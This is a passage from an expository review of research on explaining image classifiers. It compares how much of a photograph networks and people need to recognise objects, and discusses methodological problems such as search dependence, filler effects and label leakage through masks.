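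Accuracy fell in all 35 models as the distance grew, with a drop of 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and the most distant objects and an average of 14.5. Adjusting for position, size and the difficulty of particular scenes and cutouts reduced the drop to 9.9 points. Also adjusting for the measured sharpness of the pasted edges made almost no difference. The decline is therefore unlikely to come from seams, although they may still lower accuracy at every distance.

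The scenes alone also carried information. With the object removed, six representative models predicted its label correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% by chance. With the object on a black, white or noisy background, accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs.

For 76 of the 260 scenes, however, accuracy rose as the objects became more distant. Natural scenes mostly made distant objects harder to recognise, while streets, rooms and other human surroundings more often made them easier to recognise. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, but did not test this.

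How hard the beagle in the sky should be for the network depends heavily on how distance is measured. When the researchers measured distance by word meaning in WordNet, accuracy fell and then rose again. They did not test whether their own scale, which does predict the network's errors, matches human judgments of similarity. A composite that looks bizarre to people, such as the beagle in the sky, may therefore be fairly ordinary on that scale and easy for the network to classify.

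Their closer study of one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, gives another reason to report the runner-up labels. In some of the model's errors, many patches of the image pointed to the correct object, and in 98.7% of these cases the correct label was still among the top five. Listing only the winning labels would omit this and show these cases only as failures.

### Why a beagle can survive underwater

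These studies are compatible with the published composites, since the same dog can keep its label on some backgrounds and lose it on others. The beagle figure shows that some backgrounds leave the label unchanged, and the search by Xiao and colleagues shows that at least one background changes it for most objects. Neither result measures how often the background affects the label, which requires an average over many objects and scenes.

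Suppose the invented network also scores the background, adding 1 point for grass and subtracting 1 for water. "Beagle" still requires 5 points.

| Visible parts of the dog | On grass | In water |
|---|---|---|
| Face only | 7, "beagle" | 5, "beagle" |
| Body and legs, face hidden | 6, "beagle" | 4, another label |
| Body only | 4, another label | 2, another label |

The network still labels a dog's floating face correctly in water but mislabels a whole body seen from behind, although most people would find the floating face much stranger. Replacing grass with water lowers the score for the correct label by the same number of points in both images, but only the face scores high enough on grass to keep its label after the drop. If 80 out of 100 photographs show the face and the other 20 show only the body and legs, moving every dog from grass to water lowers accuracy from 100% to 80%, even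 though the network depends on the background in all 100.

An anchor search sharpens the contrast because it rejects any set of regions if too many fillers change the prediction. The regions in a finished anchor are therefore strong enough evidence to keep the prediction on most of the backgrounds in the collection. The context studies use whole objects that nobody selected for this property. Choosing only the composites with a probability above 90% then removes most of the cases in which the background nearly changed the prediction.

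Anchor composites are therefore a poor test of whether a network relies on scenery. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on composites with random backgrounds, so it learned to use backgrounds very little. It scored about 15% on backgrounds alone, where guessing would give 11% and networks trained on backgrounds scored 40% to 50%. That network and an ordinary one might both correctly label every picture in a figure like the beagle's. To tell them apart, a researcher would need images in which the dog is harder to recognize, such as a distant dog or a half-hidden face, shown against both a lawn and the sea.

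## How the network's evidence compares with human categories

Ribeiro and colleagues contrasted their composite images with how people think of a zebra or a beagle, but they tested only the network. Other researchers have also tested people, usually by measuring how little of a picture a network or a person needs to identify what it shows.

### Five per cent of the pixels

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* uses the sufficient input subsets method to study how much of a photograph a network needs. The paper uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. It deletes the least important pixels from each photograph one at a time until only 5% remain, or about 51 pixels scattered over a flat background. A ResNet20 network classified 92.5% of the complete test photographs correctly and did just as well on these remnants. The two other networks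 tested, ResNet18 and VGG16, also lost almost no accuracy. All three were slightly more confident about the remnants than about the complete photographs.

Four people then tried to classify 100 photographs reduced in the same way. They got 19.2% right on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Their accuracy was 40.0% when they saw 30% of the pixels and 68.2% when they saw half. People classify about 94% of the complete photographs correctly.

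This comparison is less fair to people than it looks, because the program picked the pixels to suit one network. Carter and colleagues gave the pixels picked for one ResNet18 to a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting values. The first network classified 94.8% of the reduced images correctly and the second only 25.8%. ResNet20 classified 29.2% correctly and VGG16 27.5%. The three networks that weren't used to pick the pixels therefore did only a little better than the four people. A fairer test would show people the 5% of pixels that help people most.

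For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used their faster, gradient-based search, deleting 100 pixels at a time. On average, Inception v3 needed only 9.1% of an image to give its label with 90% confidence. The pixels left after deletion looked meaningless and were often near the border of the picture. For a pizza, they followed the shape of the plate and the table around it, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. The researchers conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

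Their own checks weaken that conclusion. On CIFAR-10, the faster search also favoured the edges of the picture, although the original search had not done so for the same ResNet18. With ResNet20, the original search favoured the bottom border, but it favoured the centre once the program broke ties between equally unimportant pixels at random. Every one of these pixel sets was enough for the network to assign the label, so the network can classify images from border pixels. But the position of the pixels depends so much on the search that it is weak evidence of which parts of an image the network normally uses.

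The share of the image the network needed also varied greatly by label. It was highest for English foxhounds, at 40.0%, compared with 27.0% for whippets and 1.3% for bath towels. This fits the earlier point about the label list, since the network has to tell a foxhound apart from a beagle and many other hounds, while few other labels resemble a bath towel.

### Can the choice of pixels give away the label?

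There are more than 10^86 ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and identifying one of ten classes takes only about 3.3 bits. A program with access to the network's answer could therefore encode it in the choice of pixels, whatever the pixels show. For example, if it always kept pixels on the left for cats and on the right for dogs, anyone who knew the rule could name the animal without seeing the pixels' colours.

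Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that this can happen when one model learns to select features while another learns to predict from them. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found the same weakness in tests that retrain a network on altered images. They wrote the information about the class in an altered image as a sum:

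I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

C is the class, M is the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) and x′ is the altered image. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term on the right is the information the image gives about the class when the mask is already known, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information the mask gives by itself. The third is the information the mask would still add once the altered image is known. If the filler is a value that ordinary pixels rarely have, the mask is visible in the altered image, so the third term is zero. Nothing then offsets the second term, and the test counts the mask's information about the class as if it came from the pixels.

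Rong and colleagues designed ROAD to reduce this effect by filling removed pixels with noisy estimates from their neighbours. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) still raises the concern about methods that learn which features to select, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) includes ROAD among its tests for the same reason.

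Carter and colleagues filled the removed pixels with zeros, which made the mask easy to see. They gave two responses to the suspicion that the remaining pixels were meaningless. First, their program preserved the network's own prediction rather than the official label, so it could not reveal the correct label of a photograph that the network had misclassified. Second, they trained new networks on only the chosen 5% of pixels from each training photograph and tested them on the 5% chosen in the same way from each test photograph. A new ResNet20 reached 92.5% accuracy, compared with 50.3% for one trained and tested on random pixels. They took this as proof that the chosen pixels contain real patterns that hold across the whole collection.

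However, the network's prediction was right more than 92% of the time, so a code for the prediction would be nearly as useful as a code for the correct label. The results for networks trained on one another's pixels make such a code seem likely:

| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on complete photographs | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
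| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Accuracy depends almost entirely on which network chose the pixels, rather than which network was trained on them. A ResNet20 trained on complete photographs reaches 92.5%, but one trained on only the 5% of pixels chosen by a ResNet18 reaches 94.9%. This improvement is hard to explain unless the choice of pixels passed on some of the information the ResNet18 had extracted from the full image. Carter and colleagues interpret the same figures as evidence that the pixels are useful to any type of network. They may be partly right, since removing distracting pixels might also help, but their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

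A different problem with the ImageNet results is that a random tenth of a photograph's pixels, which amounts to a coarse copy of it, was enough for most of the accuracy. A new Inception v3 reached 71.4% when trained on the chosen 10% of pixels and 64.5% when trained on a random 10%. When an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the top five, random pixels did slightly better than chosen ones.

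None of this affects the finding about the original networks. They were trained on complete photographs, so they could not have learned a code based on masks, yet they still labelled the remnants with high confidence. The effect is smaller for some networks, though. With the best 10% of pixels, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 45.1%, while Inception v3's fell only from 77.2% to 73.9%.

### Fifteen networks on the same photographs

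Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared 15 networks, three from each of five families. They used ReX to find a small set of pixels that preserved the top label in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Half the photographs came from the validation set and half from the test set, for which they had no official labels. The table gives the average area of these pixel sets and the classification accuracy for six of the networks on the validation photographs.

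| Network | Area that was enough | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 Huge (version 1) | 5.0% | 89.0% |
| EVA Giant | 5.4% | 89.4% |
| ViT Large | 9.9% | 90.0% |
| ResNet152-D | 13.4% | 82.8% |
| Inception V3 | 23.9% | 80.0% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 25.0% | 81.4% |

Kelly and colleagues call the large networks "myopic" and suggest that such small regions may be a sign of overfitting, which raises safety concerns in fields such as healthcare. But they also offer the more favourable explanation that a network with a small sufficient region classifies mostly blank pictures well. A network that is disrupted by ReX's filler needs more of the photograph to overcome it.

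The second explanation seems more likely to account for most of the difference. EVA and ConvNeXt-V2 both learned partly by reconstructing hidden parts of images, so blank areas are less unusual for them. They are also more accurate than the Inception networks, which would be surprising if they were badly overfitted. There is also some evidence against the second explanation. Carter and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained with a random fifth of the pixels missing needed more pixels afterwards. Repeating the ReX comparison with several fillers would help settle the question.

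The networks also used different parts of the picture, so there is no single "network's view" to compare with the human one. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap between regions with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap. For the most accurate network of each family, the average ranged from 0.14 between EVA and Inception to 0.30 between ConvNeXt and ViT. Differences in region size explain some of the low overlap, since a region covering 5% of the picture scores only about 0.36 even when it lies entirely inside one covering 23%. Still, 0.14 is well below that limit.

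### Two disagreements between the studies

For Inception v3, Kelly and colleagues report that 23.9% of the image was needed, while Carter and colleagues report 9.1%. This gap is more puzzling because Carter and colleagues used the stricter threshold. Their search requires a probability of 90%, whereas Kelly and colleagues' method, ReX, accepts a region as soon as the original label ranks first, even with a low probability. Any region that meets the stricter requirement also meets the looser one, so Carter and colleagues should have found larger regions.

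The choice of photographs explains part of the difference between the two teams' results. Carter and colleagues could use only the 23,080 of the 50,000 validation images that the network labelled with at least 90% confidence. Kelly and colleagues chose photographs at random, so they included many for which the network's label scored only slightly above the alternatives and losing a small part of the image could change it. The two teams also obtained Inception v3 from different software libraries, and the versions may not have been identical. The filler is unlikely to be responsible, since both teams set the removed pixels to zero after adjusting the colours.

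The search method probably matters more. The gradient search can pick pixels from anywhere and uses the network's internals to find those that keep the network's confidence high. ReX starts with four rectangles, has access only to the network's outputs and can leave unnecessary pixels in the region.

So neither figure is the minimum that Inception v3 needs. A region that passes the test shows only that the smallest possible region is no larger. If the two searches found 9% and 24% on the same photograph, with the same network and filler, both results would be correct, but the second would be further from the minimum. Kelly and colleagues can still compare their 15 networks because they used the same search for all of them, although it may come closer to the minimum for some networks than for others.

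The two search methods also seem to find the evidence in opposite places. Carter and colleagues found it mostly outside the object. Kelly and colleagues note that in earlier tests, ReX's regions nearly always fell inside or overlapped a hand-drawn outline of the object. A region that covers a quarter of the picture can easily overlap the outline, but the contrast is still another reason not to judge a network's use of the background from one search method.

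The studies also had opposite results for misclassified photographs. Carter and colleagues found that networks needed fewer pixels for these than for photographs they classified correctly. Kelly and colleagues found that networks needed an extra 2.6% of the image area for misclassified photographs, after adjusting for differences between networks.

These findings concern different kinds of mistakes. Carter and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and included only mistakes that the network made with high confidence. Such a mistake may well come from a small, misleading detail, a few pixels of which would be enough to reproduce the label. Kelly and colleagues included every mistake on their 500 labelled ImageNet photographs, where many of the 1,000 labels are easily confused. For example, both ConvNeXt networks classified a photograph officially labelled "home theater" as "television". When two labels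 have nearly equal scores, covering almost anything can reverse their order, so the region has to be large. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that some of these mistakes may be errors in the official labels.

To test this explanation, a researcher could run ReX only on photographs that the network labels with at least 90% confidence and see whether the direction changes. The direction matters in practice because Kelly and colleagues suggest using the size of the region as a warning that a prediction may be wrong. Someone who used that check on CIFAR-10 would suspect the wrong set of predictions. Even on ImageNet, a difference of 2.6% of the image is small compared with the variation between photographs, and Kelly and colleagues doubt its practical value.

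### The smallest fragments that people recognise

People can also recognise objects from very little visual information. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, cropped photographs or reduced their resolution step by step until more than half of their participants could no longer name the object. The share of people who succeeded fell abruptly, by 71 percentage points on average, between the last recognisable fragment and the next smaller one. For computer vision models given the same fragments, the drop was only 14 points. The researchers concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked.

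In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) objected that Ullman and colleagues had tested the models on fragments selected for people, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 problem. When they repeated the search using a neural network instead of people to select the fragments, the network's probability for the correct label dropped by 0.99 at the last step. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, also found sharp drops for fragments selected by a computer.

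The experiment by Funke and colleagues shows that a sudden loss of recognition is not unique to human vision, but it does not show that networks are more sensitive than people. The figure of 0.99 is a change in one network's probability, while the human figure is a change in the share of people who succeeded, and a group of people will rarely all fail at the same step. The network they used, BagNet-33, also judges an image by patches of 33 × 33 pixels, which makes it unusually well suited to small crops.

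*Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared the positions of human and network fragments in the same photographs and found a Jaccard overlap of less than 6%. Human fragments were centred on meaningful parts of the object. Networks had more fragments per photograph than people did, 13.4 compared with 5.3. Pairs of similar crops that changed a network's confidence by an average of 56% changed people's success rate by only 14.5%.

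The overlap between people and networks is below 6%, but networks do not agree closely with one another either. The Dice coefficients that Kelly and colleagues report between networks correspond to roughly 8% to 18% on the same scale. These figures suggest that people differ from networks somewhat more than networks differ among themselves, but they are only a rough guide because the studies used different networks and regions of different sizes.

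People also recognise objects from small fragments. A person shown only a patch of black and white stripes would probably say "zebra". An anchor that leaves out most of the zebra or the beagle is therefore not by itself evidence that the network differs from people. To find a difference, a researcher would have to show people the same composites.

### The same answer from different shapes

Networks and people can also agree on an answer while using shape differently. Funke and colleagues made drawings of straight black lines in which the main line either did or did not form a closed outline. People picked out the closed outline 88% of the time, and a ResNet-50 trained on the task was right 99.95% of the time. This accuracy does not by itself show that the network had learned what a closed outline is.

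The researchers then altered the drawings without retraining the network. It still did well with curved lines, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed the colour or thickness of the lines. People had no trouble with white lines instead of black. BagNet-33, which cannot follow a line across the picture, reached nearly 90% on the original task, apparently by detecting the loose end of a short line. The ResNet-50 probably used a different cue, since it did well on some altered drawings that BagNet-33 failed on.

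*A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* reports that networks can also learn how small features are arranged relative to one another when pictures contain little texture, as in a collection of sketches. The arrangements they needed were still mostly local, covering at most 4% or 5% of the image. A superpixel explanation of such a network could highlight the right region without revealing whether the network was using the region's colour, texture or arrangement of lines.

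### Explanations that people drew by hand

Researchers can also compare people with networks by asking people to mark the evidence they used. For *Minimalistic Explanations*, Schuessler and Weiß (2019) photographed seven everyday objects. Four volunteers named each object and marked the regions that mattered most for their answer. The researchers then used LIME to select regions for the labels Inception v3 gave the same photographs. They call both kinds of region "anchors", but they did not test whether LIME's regions preserved the label when the rest of the image was filled in differently, so these are not anchors in Ribeiro and colleagues' sense.

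Twenty participants were shown the cut-out regions, and 15 returned the questionnaire. They named the object correctly in 75.6% of cases when the regions explained a correct label and in 18.5% when they explained a wrong one. The regions therefore usually contained enough to identify the object if the label was right, which is encouraging for superpixel explanations in general, although the two figures are not a comparison between people and LIME.

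Participants rated their trust in a classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.83 when a person had made the explanation, 28% higher than the 2.99 average when LIME had made it. The paper's abstract gives 79%, but that figure matches the difference between the ratings for correct labels (3.89) and wrong labels (2.17).

Participants could hardly tell people's explanations from the algorithm's when they saw one at a time, and were right 57% of the time. They were right 83% of the time when they saw both kinds alongside the original photograph. Some remarked that people had focused on the overall shape and on regions that belong together, while the algorithm had picked out distinctive patterns within smaller areas.

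With seven objects, four volunteers and colleagues as participants, this pilot can't establish how human explanations differ from LIME's in general. The researchers also told volunteers to consider, if in doubt, which regions would make the object much harder to identify if removed. This instruction concerns necessary features, while LIME selects regions that raise the probability of the label. Some of the difference between the volunteers' explanations and LIME's may therefore come from the instructions rather than from the way people see.

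The pilot revealed a limit of all superpixel methods. Volunteers often circled several overlapping regions because the arrangement of those regions mattered. One volunteer mistook a bottle opener for a key and circled almost the entire object. An anchor can require two regions to appear together, but it cannot show that the label depends on one being above the other, because every composite leaves the kept regions in their original places. Testing for this would require moving the regions.

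### Are legs essential to a beagle?

Ribeiro and colleagues did not ask people whether they consider legs essential to a beagle, but research on categories suggests that people do not consider them essential.

In *Family Resemblances* (1975), Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis asked students to list the attributes of 20 members of each of six categories, such as furniture, fruit and vehicles. Very few attributes applied to all 20 members, and in some categories none did. Instead, overlapping groups of members shared different attributes, as relatives do. The more attributes an item shared with other members, the more typical people judged it to be. A chair, for example, is a more typical piece of furniture than a telephone.

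On this account, having four legs is typical of dogs and counts towards membership, but isn't required. A dog with three legs is less typical, but people would still call it a dog because it has so many other features of dogs. The invented network in the previous section, which adds up points for visible parts, works in much the same way. Like people, it would still classify an animal as a dog if legs were missing but the face was visible.

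People judge what an animal is by more than its appearance. In *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989), the psychologist Frank Keil described experiments in which children heard about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look and smell like a skunk. The youngest children tended to say it was now a skunk, while older ones, at around nine or ten, mostly said it was still a raccoon. The older children judged manufactured objects differently, and accepted that a coffeepot altered to serve as a bird feeder had become a bird feeder. They apparently assumed that animals have an inner nature that surgery and dye could not change.

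By that standard, legs are even less essential, because a beagle that loses its legs in an accident is still a beagle. No other visible feature is essential either. For most people, a dog is presumably a beagle because its parents were beagles, and a photograph cannot show this. A network that has only pixels must rely on typical features, as people do when they look at a photograph.

Neither study used photographs of beagles, so they do not replace the missing test. They suggest that Ribeiro and colleagues treated two separate questions as one: what makes something a beagle, and what people use to recognise one. A feature matters for recognition if it distinguishes the object from the alternatives. *Object Recognition in Mental Representations* uses the example of a hammer, whose metal head should bring the tool to mind much more readily than its wooden handle. A beagle's legs, like the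 handle, are less useful for recognition because many other animals have similar ones. Yet a hammer without a handle is incomplete, and most people would say the same of a dog without legs.

The human body is a better example of a possible difference between people and the network. People who see a beagle's face on a human body would probably say that it is a man in a mask or an edited photograph, because they know that no such animal exists. The network cannot give either answer because neither is on its list of labels. A fair comparison would require people to choose from the same list, and many might then choose "beagle" too. If they did, the difference would be mostly due to the available labels, not to how people and the network recognise beagles.

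### Should an explanation match what people expect?

If an explanation of a beagle photograph highlights the lead and a patch of pavement, many people would suspect a fault in the network. Carter and colleagues describe a case in which a network seemed good at detecting skin cancer but relied on rulers in the photographs, which dermatologists had included when they already suspected cancer. The ruler was a valid clue in that collection, so ordinary accuracy tests did not expose the problem, but the clue would be useless on a photograph taken before any doctor suspected cancer.

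Carter and colleagues believe that relying on the scattered pixels they found is a similar fault, which they call overinterpretation. They recommend combining several networks or training with some pixels missing. Training ResNet20 with a fifth of the pixels missing lowered its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from 92.5% to 91.0%, but raised it from 69.4% to 75.5% on photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. The network also needed more pixels to label an image confidently. They suggest that removing random pixels disrupts the misleading patterns. But training on damaged images could improve accuracy on such images for other reasons, so the result does not show that small sufficient sets cause poor performance.

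Carter and colleagues argue strongly that an accurate explanation has to show any pattern the network really uses, even one that looks meaningless. Others might blame the explanation and look for a method whose regions make more sense, but Carter and colleagues argue that such a method would persuade people that the network works as intended. They can therefore criticise the network's behaviour while defending explanations that report it accurately.

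Researchers still sometimes treat agreement with human expectations as a sign of accuracy. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* measures how well the most important pixels match object outlines from Segment Anything 2 and boxes from ImageNet, and treats the results as evidence that its method is faithful to the network. As in the malaria test, an accurate explanation scores badly on such measures if the network relied on something else. These measures are reasonable only if independent evidence shows that the network uses the object. Choosing the explanation that people trust most has the same drawback, since participants in the 2019 pilot placed more trust in regions that had nothing to do with the network.

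However, Carter and colleagues' argument does not show that every strange explanation is accurate. The border pixels in their study depended on the search method, and a filler can also produce strange regions. Before concluding that the network uses the pavement, someone should check whether the pavement still matters with a different search method and a different filler. Testing the network on photographs of beagles on grass and without a lead would provide even better evidence.

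Even a confirmed difference between a network and people is not always a fault in the network. Funke and colleagues point out that people's poor performance on image fragments selected for a network does not mean that human vision lacks something critical, and the same reasoning applies to networks. The evidence a network relies on does need to be present when someone uses the network. A network that recognizes a beagle by its coat pattern will have that evidence wherever the dog goes, even if a person would have looked at the ears first, but a network that relies on the pavement will not. Human expectations can help people notice that the pavement is suspicious, as long as the explanation was made without using those expectations.
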